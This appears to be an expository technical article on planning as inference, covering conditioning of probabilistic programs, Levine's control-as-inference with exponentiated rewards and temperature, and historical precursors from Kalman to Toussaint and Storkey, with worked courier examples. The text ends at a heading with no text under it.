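# Probabilistic programs as task definitions and planning as inference

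## What does it mean to define a task by conditioning a program?

Planning as inference is an approach in artificial intelligence, statistics and control theory that treats choosing an action as a probability problem. It starts from a model of how things might go, in which the agent's own actions are uncertain too. The planner assumes that the task succeeded, works out how probable each action is under that assumption, and acts on the result. The model can be a computer program that makes random choices, and someone then defines the task by writing a condition into the program. Most work on artificial agents uses an older approach, which defines the task as a reward to maximise.

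### A task as a reward

The usual mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, such as the position of a robot, and the agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

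A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, meaning one complete sequence of states and actions, and the total reward along the trajectory is the return. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product in which the agent and the world take turns:

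p(trajectory) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

Here s is a state, a is an action and π is the policy. The agent controls only the π factors, and the environment determines the rest. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all trajectories, weighted by their probability.

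A courier must get a parcel to the top floor before an office closes. The courier arrives in time with probability 0.9 by the stairs and 0.5 by the lift. The reward is 1 for a delivery in time and 0 otherwise. If the courier takes the stairs with probability q and the lift otherwise, the expected return is 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so the best policy is to always take the stairs, which gives an expected return of 0.9.

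### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The other half of the vocabulary comes from Bayesian statistics, where the business is to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) illustrate it with Captchas, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to tell people from software. The prior is the distribution over strings before anyone looks at an image. The likelihood is the probability of getting this particular image from a given string. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over strings once the image is known:

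p(string | image) = p(image | string) · p(string) / p(image)

The denominator is the same for every string and only makes the posterior add up to one. Computing it is the hard part because it requires summing over every possible string. For one very noisy image in the textbook, the posterior does not clearly favor either of two readings that differ in one letter, a B or an R.

Entropy and KL divergence describe what such an update does to a distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is the average of −log p over the outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has zero. The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is the average, taken under q, of log(q/p). It is zero only when the two are identical, and it depends on their order, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If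 q gives any probability to an outcome that p rules out, the divergence is infinite. Conditioning never causes this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so an outcome with prior probability zero stays at zero.

In the Captcha case somebody has seen the image, but conditioning does not require an actual observation. Van de Meent and colleagues also describe a graphics program that grows random trees for a film, drawing branch lengths and angles by chance. Suppose the director wants a tree that does not touch the wall behind it. The programmer conditions the program on "the tree misses the wall", and the posterior is a distribution over trees that all miss the wall and otherwise look like the original ones. Nobody observed such a tree, and the condition only describes what the director wants, but the posterior is calculated exactly as if the condition were evidence.

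### The program and its three operations

A program of this kind is a probabilistic program: it makes random choices, somebody can condition it, and it therefore defines a posterior over its own runs. The courier's errand looks like this in WebPPL, a small probabilistic language built on JavaScript:

```
var errand = function() {
  var route = sample(Categorical({vs: ['stairs', 'lift'], ps: [0.5, 0.5]}))
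  var pSuccess = (route == 'stairs') ? 0.9 : 0.5
  var delivered = sample(Bernoulli({p: pSuccess}))
  condition(delivered)
  return route
}

var posterior = Infer({method: 'enumerate'}, errand)
viz(posterior)
```

The first operation, `sample`, draws a random value. The program uses it once for the route, to express the prior over actions, and once for the outcome, to express chance in the world. The second, `condition`, removes every run in which its argument is false. This turns the program from a simulation of couriers into a task definition, with "delivered" as the success event. `Infer` then computes a distribution over the program's return value, here by listing every possible run.

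The third operation, `factor`, does not appear in the listing. According to WebPPL's documentation page *Conditioning*, it adds a score to the log probability of a run, which multiplies the run's weight by the exponential of the score. Suppose the courier dislikes climbing. Adding `factor(-1)` to every run that uses the stairs multiplies the weight of those runs by 0.368. Those runs remain possible, but the posterior probability of the stairs falls to 0.40, making the lift the more probable choice. A `condition` is the extreme case of a `factor`, with a score of zero for runs that pass and minus infinity for runs that fail.

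With two routes and two outcomes, the computer can list every run. Larger programs have far too many runs to list, so the usual approach is to sample. Rejection sampling runs the program repeatedly and discards each run that violates a condition. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) describes this as the simplest method but notes that it can be highly inefficient. Importance weighting keeps the runs and weights each one in proportion to the probability that its choices meet the condition. Sequential Monte Carlo starts many runs side by side, pauses them at each condition, and replaces low-weight runs with copies of high-weight ones before continuing. *A Compilation Target for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014) builds this method into its system.

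In a thousand runs of the errand, about 500 take the stairs, and 450 of those deliver in time. The other 500 or so take the lift, and 250 of those deliver in time. Rejection sampling discards the 300 failures, which leaves 700 runs, 450 of them by the stairs. Importance weighting gives the same ratio without simulating the deliveries, by assigning each stairs run a weight of 0.9 and each lift run a weight of 0.5.

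### Conditioning is not maximising

That ratio, 450 to 250, gives the stairs a posterior probability of 0.643. A courier who samples a route from this posterior for a new delivery succeeds with probability 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5, or 0.757. This is better than the 0.70 from choosing by coin toss but well below the 0.90 from always taking the stairs. The posterior's KL divergence from the prior is only 0.06 bits, whereas the always-climb policy's is 1 bit.

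The calculation is correct. More than a third of the couriers who arrive in time did take the lift. But the posterior describes how successful couriers got there, which is a poor guide to how a courier should go. The *Social cognition* chapter of Probabilistic Models of Cognition, an online textbook that uses such programs to model people, acknowledges this limitation in a similar example. Sally wants a cookie from a vending machine with two buttons, one that delivers a cookie with probability 0.9 and another that does so with probability 0.1. Conditioning on her getting a cookie makes her press the better button nine times in ten, and the chapter notes that this is technically not the optimal way to choose.

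We can get closer by conditioning on more than one success. Suppose the courier picks a route once and uses it for two deliveries, whose outcomes are independent given the route. If we condition on both arriving, the weights become 0.81 for the stairs and 0.25 for the other route, and the probability of the stairs rises to 0.764. Each further success multiplies the odds in favour of the stairs by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

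| Successes conditioned on | Probability of the stairs | Success rate on a new delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.865 |
| 8 | 0.991 | 0.896 |
| Always the stairs | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Statisticians have used both halves of this lesson for decades. Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua (1999), in *Decision Analysis by Augmented Probability Simulation*, weight each simulated run by its utility, a number for how good the outcome is, and show that each decision is then drawn with probability proportional to its expected utility. The best decision is therefore the mode, the one drawn most often, though it can still be a minority of the draws. In their worked example, a physician chooses among four rules for treating a suspected disease, and the best is to treat only patients who show the symptom. Their table of probabilities and utilities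 implies an expected utility of 6.76 for that rule, against 6.41 for treating no one, 4.83 for treating everyone and 4.48 for treating only patients without the symptom. The best rule therefore gets 30 percent of the draws and the runner-up 28.5 percent. In a sample of 1,000, the size they used, that is a lead of about sixteen draws, which is less than the ordinary random variation in such a count. A physician who drew one rule at random from this distribution would pick an inferior rule seven times in ten.

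The remedy is again repetition. Muller (1998), in *Simulation Based Optimal Design*, calls flat expected utilities a serious weakness of the method and proposes sampling from a more sharply peaked distribution with the same maximum. Raising the probabilities to a power does this, and a whole-number power n is equivalent to repeating the weighting n times independently. The closer the options' original probabilities are, the more repetitions are needed. Eight repetitions give the courier's better route 99 percent of the probability, while the physician's rule needs about 86 to reach the same level.

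Some authors consider a single conditioning step simply wrong as a theory of rational choice. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) discuss a well-known example in which two friends hope to meet but cannot phone each other. Each goes to the first of two bars with probability 0.55. Conditioning Alice's choice on meeting Bob raises the probability that she picks the first bar to 0.60. Tolpin and Dobkin call this irrational because if Alice wants to meet Bob and knows which bar he favours, she should always go there. They attribute part of the problem to the program expressing the preference between bars as a probability but the wish to meet as an absolute requirement.

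Still, they allow that a mixed choice may be correct. A man who eats scrambled eggs on six mornings in ten and porridge on the others may want that mix, and be less happy eating eggs every day. This defence is fair when the prior represents a real taste for variety. It doesn't apply to the courier, whose even prior was only a placeholder for a decision not yet made.

### Two ways to put the question

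A task can be defined as maximising a number, or as supposing that a goal was reached and inferring what was done. Maximisation needs a reward and a set of policies to search, and it returns a policy that no other policy beats. Conditioning needs a prior over actions and a success event, and it returns a distribution over actions. In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint compares conditioning to perception. A sensor system infers the state of the world from observations, while a planner infers actions from goals, which Toussaint calls "mental observations" of future events. For example, someone who walks past an advertisement for ice cream imagines eating some, and inference fills in the steps that lead to it.

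The prior over actions affects the result of conditioning but not of maximising. Suppose the courier habitually takes the lift nine times in ten. The best policy is still to take the stairs every time. But conditioning on one success gives the stairs a posterior probability of only 0.167, and the lift remains more probable until we condition on four successes. With fewer than four, choosing the most probable action gives the wrong answer, though it gives the right one under an even prior. Staying near the prior is useful if it holds knowledge that the success event leaves out, such as which routes are safe, but gets in the way if it only reflects habit.

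The two questions also differ in what they can take as input. We can condition on a delivery because it is an event that either happens or doesn't. Many tasks instead have a reward that can take a range of values at every step, and a number is not an event. Bielza and colleagues handle this by making a run's weight proportional to its utility. Levine instead attaches an artificial yes-or-no "optimality variable" to each time step, sets its probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward, and conditions on all of these variables being "yes".

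## How does an exponentiated reward turn control into a posterior?

Levine's optimality variable for time step t, written O_t, is 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 if it was not. The probability of a 1 depends on the reward r and on a temperature α:

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp( r(s_t, a_t) / α )

The temperature is a positive number that the designer chooses. At a temperature of 1, a reward of 0 makes "yes" certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.368, and a reward of −3 gives it 0.050. As with the tree that misses the wall, nobody observes a "yes".

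In a probabilistic program, this amounts to flipping a biased coin at every step and conditioning on heads. The statement `factor(reward / temperature)` has the same effect without a coin flip.

The rewards in these examples are negative because the exponential of a positive number is greater than one. A reward of 2, for example, would give "yes" a probability of 7.4. If the reward has an upper limit, the designer can subtract that limit from every reward. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) includes this subtraction in its definition, exp((r − c)/temperature), where c is the largest reward. Alternatively, the designer can treat the exponential as a weight, which has no upper limit, instead of a probability. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "really just a non-negative weighting term".

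### The posterior over trajectories

Conditioning on "yes" at all T steps multiplies the prior probability of a trajectory by T exponentials. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the rewards enter only through their sum, the return:

p(trajectory | all O = 1) ∝ p(s₁) · p(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | s₂) · … · exp( return / α )

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The factors p(a | s) are the action prior.

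From here on, each action has one certain outcome, so a possible transition has probability 1 and an impossible one has probability 0. If outcomes were random, conditioning would also change the probabilities of chance events, and a planner would plan as if chance will favor it. If the action prior gives every possible trajectory the same probability, the posterior depends only on the return, and the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest return. Finding it is ordinary planning, which Murphy describes as a shortest-path problem.

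The other trajectories keep some probability too. For a single choice between an action with reward −1 and one with reward −3, the weights at temperature 1 are 0.368 and 0.050. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 0.5 the exponents double to −2 and −6, and the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02.

### Working backwards to a policy

To turn the distribution over whole trajectories into a rule for acting, an agent in state s needs the posterior probability of each action, given that this step and all later ones are optimal. It can ignore the earlier steps because the process is Markov.

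Levine gets this probability from "backward messages". The message β_t(s, a) is the probability that every optimality variable from step t to the end is 1, given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The message β_t(s) is the same probability before the agent has picked an action. The calculation starts at the end:

1. At the last step, β_T(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) / α ).
2. Averaging over the action prior gives the message for the state: β_t(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) · β_t(s, a).
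3. One step earlier, β_t(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) / α ) · β_{t+1}(s′), where s′ is the state that action a leads to.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the calculation reaches the first time step.

Bayes' rule then gives the policy as p(a | s) · β_t(s, a) / β_t(s). Two actions over thirty steps make more than a billion action sequences, but the recursion visits each combination of state, action and time step only once.

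The messages look more familiar as logarithms. Let Q(s, a) = α log β(s, a) and V(s) = α log β(s), where multiplying by α keeps both in the units of the reward. Levine assumes a uniform action prior and drops it as a constant, which leaves three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) / α )

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

The first line is the Bellman equation of ordinary planning, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q, but the second line uses a soft maximum, to which every action contributes, so V is called the soft value. At temperature 1, the last line is exp(Q − V).

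In the example with rewards −1 and −3, the soft value at temperature 1 is log(0.368 + 0.050), or −0.873. The policy gives the first action probability exp(−1 + 0.873), which is 0.88 again. This soft value is higher than even the better reward, −1.

### Where the extra value comes from

The difference is entropy. Suppose someone looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the posterior, measured by KL divergence. With certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory under a policy π is the product of its action probabilities. The logarithm of the posterior is the return divided by α, minus a constant. The KL divergence is therefore the average, over trajectories that π produces, of

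Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) − return / α + constant

The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy. Multiplying by −α turns the minimisation into a maximisation of

average return + α · (sum of the policy's entropies at the states it visits)

This is the maximum-entropy objective. The soft policy reproduces the posterior exactly, so its KL divergence is zero and no policy scores higher.

The example confirms this. Choosing the actions with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 gives an average reward of −1.238 and an entropy of 0.365 (using natural logarithms), for a total of −0.873. Always taking the better action gives a reward of −1 and no entropy, for a total of −1. Choosing by coin toss gives an average reward of −2 and an entropy of 0.693, for a total of −1.307.

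*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) derives the same objective by fitting a policy to a distribution that favours high-reward trajectories, and stresses that the entropy bonus comes from the inference problem itself. Murphy works in the other direction, starting from the objective at a single state, requiring the probabilities to sum to one, and setting the derivative to zero. This makes log π equal to Q/α plus a constant, which is the soft policy again. So a designer who conditions on exponentiated rewards also rewards randomness, intentionally or not.

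### Counting paths

A courier comes to a fork. One way is a street straight to the office, with a return of −1. The other leads to a square with three lanes to the office, each with a return of −2, so the street is the better choice.

At temperature 1, the single path by the street has a weight of 0.368. The three lanes have a weight of 0.135 each, or 0.406 in total. The soft value of the square is therefore log 0.406, or −0.90, which is higher than the street's −1, so the courier heads for the square with probability 0.52.

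The street is still the most probable single path, with probability 0.475, compared with 0.175 for each lane. A planner that picks the most probable complete trajectory would therefore take the street, but one that picks the most probable first step would take the square.

In the maximum-entropy objective, choosing evenly among three lanes adds an entropy bonus of log 3, or about 1.10, which is more than the 1 unit of reward lost by taking them. The bonus shrinks as the temperature falls, and below a temperature of about 0.91 the street is again the more probable first step.

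What went wrong is that the calculation dropped the action prior. A uniform prior is only a harmless constant if every state offers the same number of actions. Here it is 1 in the street and 1/3 in the square. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) keeps it in the formula, where A is the number of actions:

V(s) = α log [ (1/A) · Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) / α ) ]

The square's message then falls from 0.406 to 0.135, its soft value falls to −2, and the street's probability becomes 0.73. Levine points out that a designer can also include any action prior in the reward by adding α log p(a | s). In the square, this means subtracting a further 1.10 from the reward for each lane.

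Restoring the prior replaces the entropy bonus in the objective with a penalty equal to α times the KL divergence of the policy from the prior. The objective is then no longer higher just because there are many options.

A probabilistic program normalises the prior automatically, because each random choice draws from a distribution that adds up to one:

```
var walk = function() {
  var way = uniformDraw(['street', 'square'])
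  var lane = (way == 'street') ? 'straight on'
                               : uniformDraw(['left', 'middle', 'right'])
  factor(way == 'street' ? -1 : -2)
  return way
}
```

Inference on this program gives the street a probability of 0.73. But if the programmer writes the same walk as one draw from four complete routes, the probability goes back to 0.475. A uniform prior is uniform over whatever the programmer treats as a single choice, and the reward doesn't determine what that should be.

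The prior can be non-uniform, and in robotics it usually encodes existing knowledge. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) surveys controllers that plan a short way ahead, carry out the first action and then replan. These controllers often centre the next prior on the previous plan, and the prior can also include motor limits or a pretrained policy. Honda compares four bell-shaped priors on a simple cost function. A narrow prior close to the best action gives the best result, and a narrow prior far from it gives the worst because it assigns almost no probability to low-cost actions.

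### What the temperature does

The table returns to the choice between rewards of −1 and −3, with a prior of one half for each action.

| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Average reward | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | −1.90 | −1.95 |
| 2 | 0.73 | −1.54 | −1.76 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −1.24 | −1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | −1.04 | −1.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.07 |

At very high temperatures, the reward has little effect and the policy is close to the prior. As the temperature falls towards zero, the soft maximum approaches the true maximum, the three equations approach those of ordinary planning, and the policy concentrates all its probability on the best action. This holds for any prior that gives the best action some probability.

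The temperature α also determines how much reward it takes to outweigh the prior. If the prior favours one action by nine to one, the other action needs α log 9 more reward to become equally probable in the posterior. That is about 2.2 units at temperature 1 and 1.1 at temperature 0.5.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the drawbacks of using any positive temperature. The policy is suboptimal for the original reward; in the table, it loses 0.24 at temperature 1. It also gives some probability to catastrophic actions. At temperature 1, an action that is ten units worse than the only alternative is still chosen about once in 22,000 choices, which is not negligible for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

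However, Honda notes that a very low temperature makes the posterior so sharply peaked that the peak is hard to find by sampling, and can make a controller less robust to disturbances. Engineers have to tune the temperature for each application, and many do it by hand.

### Scaling and shifting the reward

With an exponentiated reward, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the policy, whereas in ordinary planning the best policy stays the same. The reward only appears divided by the temperature, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature. Levine notes that the temperature therefore adds no generality and only makes the trade-off explicit.

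The units of the reward therefore matter. If the rewards of −1 and −3 are minutes lost, the odds in favour of the better action at temperature 1 are e², or about 7 to 1. In seconds, the same rewards are −60 and −180, and the odds become e¹²⁰, which makes the better action practically certain. To keep the same odds, a designer who converts the reward from minutes to seconds also has to multiply the temperature by 60.

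Adding a constant to the reward of every step usually does not change the policy. If all trajectories have T steps, the constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. Subtracting the largest reward to keep the probabilities at or below one therefore leaves the policy unchanged.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step affects the policy if trajectories differ in length. Suppose one route takes a single step with reward 1, another takes three steps with reward 1 each, and the prior gives them equal probability. The returns are 1 and 3, so the longer route has posterior probability 0.88 at temperature 1. Subtracting 1 from every step makes both returns zero, and each route then has probability 0.5. To prevent this change, we can make the trajectories equally long by having the shorter one wait for two steps in a finished state. Waiting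 has a reward of 0, which becomes −1 after the shift. The returns are then −2 and 0, and the longer route again has probability 0.88.

The shift also matters when conditioning on failure, so the exponential can safely be treated as a mere weight only when conditioning on success. *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference* (2024) derives one policy from success (O = 1) and a second, "non-optimal" policy from failure (O = 0). With rewards of −1 and −3 at temperature 1, the two actions fail with probabilities 0.63 and 0.95, so conditioning on failure gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. If the designer first subtracts the largest reward from both, the better action never fails, and conditioning on failure gives it a probability of zero.

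### Why the exponential?

Levine admits that the definition may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary", and justifies it by the posterior it produces. The simplest of the better reasons is that rewards add along a trajectory while probabilities multiply. A function that turns sums into products must satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) · f(y), and the only continuous, increasing functions that do so are exponentials. The temperature determines which exponential to use.

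Other weightings can rank runs in the wrong order. If a planner multiplied the raw rewards of each step, a run with rewards 3 and 3 would get a weight of 9 and a run with rewards 1 and 6 would get a weight of 6, although the second run has the higher return. Bielza and colleagues could weight runs by raw utility because they assigned one utility to each complete run.

The exponential makes the log probability of optimality equal to the reward. Millidge (2021) calls it a mathematical trick in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*.

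The second reason is maximum entropy. Among distributions over trajectories with a given average return, the one with the most entropy has this exponential form. If there is a prior, the exponential form is the one closest to it in KL divergence. In this sense, the exponential adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the average return. But the argument depends on the average return being the right thing to hold fixed, and on entropy or KL divergence being the right way to measure those assumptions.

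Rawat calls the exponential a modelling assumption, "not a derivation from first principles", and says its users picked it so that the posterior would match reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. This seems right, and it means the match is not evidence that control really is inference. But the form has a history outside the field. Rawat notes that the soft value is identical to a quantity in Daniel McFadden's theory of how people choose between discrete options, such as ways of travelling to work.

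Other choices are possible. Honda mentions the cross-entropy method, which keeps only the sampled plans above a threshold and samples again around them. *Follow the Winners* (2026) weights trajectories by their rank among the samples instead of by the exponential of their return. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the ranks, so the problem with minutes and seconds disappears. The drawback is that ranking discards how much better the best trajectory was than the others.

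A third option is the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which works with positive rewards because it always lies between 0 and 1. It is close to the exponential for very negative rewards but levels off for positive ones. Unlike with the exponential, adding a constant to every reward changes the posterior. Under an even prior, rewards of −1 and −3 give the better action a posterior probability of 0.85, and adding 4 to both reduces it to 0.57.

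The choice between the sigmoid and the exponential can matter a great deal. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options whose values drift over time and can be observed only through noisy rewards. He derived one decision rule from the sigmoid and another from the exponential, and ran both in 1,000 simulations with four options and 200 steps. In the mixed setting, the exponential rule lost 163.8 units of discounted reward compared with always picking the best option, while the sigmoid rule lost 39.2 and a rule that never explores lost 59.5. The exponential rule also came last of the three in the other two settings.

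Piray traces the failure to the algebra of the exponential, in which reward noise contributes only a constant that cancels in the posterior. The rule therefore cannot distinguish an option worth trying again because its value has drifted from one whose rewards are merely noisy. The test puts the exponential at somewhat of a disadvantage, since Piray ran it at a temperature of 1, where the rule's bonus for uncertain options is 20 times the variance. A higher temperature would shrink that bonus in proportion, but the noise would still cancel.

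## How did planning come to be treated as inference?

The exponentiated reward is one of several ways to turn a task into a probability, and it was not the first. Histories of the idea start at different points. In *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference*, Milosevic, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) begin with work the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) credit Hagai Attias with introducing the framework in 2003.

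### Precursors

Kalman studied two problems. In control, an engineer steers a system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In filtering, the engineer estimates the state of such a system from noisy measurements. Lecture slides by Todorov (2014) set the two solutions side by side, and both rely on a recursion known as the Riccati equation. In one dimension, with every coefficient equal to 1, it reads

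new value = 1 + old value / (1 + old value)

In filtering, the value is the variance of the estimate, and the calculation runs forward from the first measurement. In control, the value is the penalty for being one unit away from the target, and the calculation runs backward from the end. Starting from 1, both calculations give 1.5, then 1.6, then 1.615.

This match is hard to extend to other systems. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov extends it by relating exponentiated costs to probabilities, and finds that only some control problems have a counterpart in estimation.

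In 1988 Gregory Cooper converted influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, utilities and chance events, into belief networks, which contain only chance events. He replaced the utility with a yes-or-no event whose probability increases linearly with the utility, so the decision that makes "yes" most probable also has the highest expected utility. Wu and Khardon (2022), in *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces*, trace another line of work to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1997 improved a policy by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between inferring hidden variables and refitting a model's parameters to the result.

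### Conditioning on a goal

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treats actions as hidden variables with a prior and conditions on reaching a goal state within a set number of steps. *Probabilistic Inference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes the result as

p(a_t | s₁, s_T = goal)

There is no reward. Standard forward and backward passes compute this posterior for every time step, as they do when inferring a system's hidden states from its measurements.

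The drawback is that someone has to choose the horizon T. Suppose a courier has a short route, which takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.6, and a long route, which takes five steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. Both routes have equal prior probability, and a courier who arrives early waits at the office. With a horizon of three steps, the short route has posterior probability 1. With a horizon of five, the long route has posterior probability 0.6. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, criticise this ad hoc horizon and add that the most probable action sequence does not maximise expected future reward. A fixed sequence also cannot react to what happens on the way.

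### A logarithm that makes the equations linear

Meanwhile, control theorists were deriving the exponential in a different way. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. Its unknown, J(x, t), is the lowest expected cost from state x at time t. The equation is hard to solve partly because it contains the square of J's slope.

Kappen, in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), considers systems in which the control acts linearly and has a quadratic cost, while the dynamics and the other costs can be as complicated as we like. He substitutes J = −λ log ψ. For the right constant λ, the squared terms cancel and leave a linear equation, whose solution is an average:

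ψ(x, t) = average of exp(−path cost / λ) over uncontrolled paths from x

The path cost here excludes the control cost. A computer can estimate the average by simulating the system without steering it. The formula has the same form as Levine's backward message, with the uncontrolled motion as the prior and λ as the temperature. But the designer cannot choose this temperature freely. In one dimension, if the control enters with coefficient 1, λ is the noise variance multiplied by the weight on the control cost. In several dimensions, the noise and the control must act in the same directions, and the control cost must be lower in directions where the noise is stronger.

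Kappen illustrates the effect of noise with a drunken spider that can walk home across a narrow bridge or around a lake. With little noise, the bridge is better because it is shorter, but a spider that sways a lot should go around. Far from the lake, it should also put off the decision, since a random sway may carry it to one side without effort.

Kappen acknowledges that others used the logarithm in control before him. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, finds an earlier sampling method in papers that Itami published in 2001 and 2003. She also notes that path integral control is still optimal only for problems whose equations the logarithm can make linear. Engineers nevertheless use it more widely, for example to update a four-legged robot's controls 100 times a second.

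Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), found a similar simplification for discrete states. The system moves from state i to state j with probability p(j | i) if nobody intervenes. The controller can replace these probabilities with any others, p′, except that impossible moves stay impossible. It pays a state cost q(i) at each step, plus the KL divergence of p′ from p. The lowest expected total cost v then satisfies

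v(i) = min over p′ of [ q(i) + KL(p′ ‖ p) + Σ_j p′(j | i) · v(j) ]

Calculus gives the best p′ directly: it is proportional to p(j | i) · exp(−v(j)). Putting this back into the equation removes the minimum:

v(i) = q(i) − log Σ_j p(j | i) · exp(−v(j))

The change of variable z(i) = exp(−v(i)) then removes the logarithm as well:

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) · Σ_j p(j | i) · z(j)

This is a linear equation, which a computer can solve by repeated multiplication.

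Suppose a courier is looking for an office and, without control, has a 0.5 probability of finding it each minute. Each minute of searching has a cost of 1, and the office has a cost of 0, so its z is 1. For the searching state, the equation becomes z = 0.368 × (0.5 + 0.5z), which gives z = 0.225 and v = 1.49. The best control raises the probability of finding the office each minute to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.225), or 0.82. The average total cost would be 2 without control, and 1 + log 2, or 1.69, with control that makes success certain.

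The number 0.225 is also the probability that the courier reaches the office with "yes" at every minute, if each minute of uncontrolled searching gets a "yes" with probability exp(−1). Solving the control problem is therefore the same calculation as conditioning on optimality variables. This works even though the transitions are random, because in this model the controller can actually change their probabilities by incurring a penalty.

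Most agents cannot adjust probabilities this freely, so Todorov also approximated ordinary problems with linear ones. On a small grid world with random costs, the approximate values closely matched the true ones (R² = 0.986), but he had no guarantee that this would hold in general. He also introduced Z-learning, which estimates z from experience. It learned faster than Q-learning, the standard method, on the larger of two test problems and equally fast on the smaller. Both methods followed the same random policy, and Todorov notes that Q-learning can do better with a less random one.

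### A random horizon in place of the exponential

Toussaint and Storkey found a way to do without the exponential. Their model checks for a reward at only one time step, chosen at random, so there is no sum of rewards to convert into a product of probabilities:

1. Rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and treat each one as the probability of a yes-or-no event, P(r = 1 | s, a).
2. Draw a horizon T with probability P(T) = (1 − γ) · γ^T. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.
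3. Follow the policy until step T, and draw r at that step only.
4. Choose the policy that makes r = 1 most probable.

The likelihood of a policy π is the average over horizons:

P(r = 1; π) = Σ_T P(T) · P(r = 1 | T; π) = (1 − γ) · Σ_T γ^T · (average reward at step T)

The last sum is the expected discounted return, V. The likelihood is therefore (1 − γ)V, so the same policy maximises both. The result holds for random outcomes and for any bounded reward.

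The courier's choice of route now depends on the discount factor γ. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of 0.6 × 0.9², or 0.486, and the long one has 0.9 × 0.9⁵, or 0.531. Their likelihoods are a tenth of these returns, so the long route is better by either measure. With γ = 0.8, the returns are 0.384 and 0.295, so the short route is better.

Toussaint and Storkey treat the policy as a parameter and look for the value that makes the reward most probable. This objective contains no entropy term, because the policy does not have to reproduce a posterior over trajectories. Under the resulting policy, the courier choosing between the stairs and the lift always takes the stairs.

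The posterior can still be used to search for the best policy, as Toussaint and Storkey do with EM. The first step computes the probability of each action given a reward, which is proportional to π(a | s) · Q(s, a), where Q is the ordinary expected return, not the soft one. The second step makes this posterior the new policy. For the courier, each round has the same effect as conditioning on one more success, so the probability of taking the stairs approaches 1. In their experiments, Toussaint and Storkey used a greedier second step that immediately chooses the action with the highest Q.

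With exact inference, the greedy version is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, though it calculates the quantities differently. Because it indexes the backward messages by the number of steps left, one forward and one backward pass cover every horizon. In a noisy maze of 100 by 100 cells, the method needed fewer evaluations of the transition model than policy iteration or value iteration. But it used its knowledge of the start state, and Toussaint and Storkey warn against overstating the result because the older methods could use that knowledge too.

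More usefully, a planner can use approximate inference methods. In a second experiment, the position was continuous and stronger actions were noisier. Using Gaussian approximations, the planner learned to take a strong action first and then smaller, more precise ones, as a golfer does. Later that year, *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) extended the approach to agents that cannot observe the full state.

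### Learning rewards from behaviour

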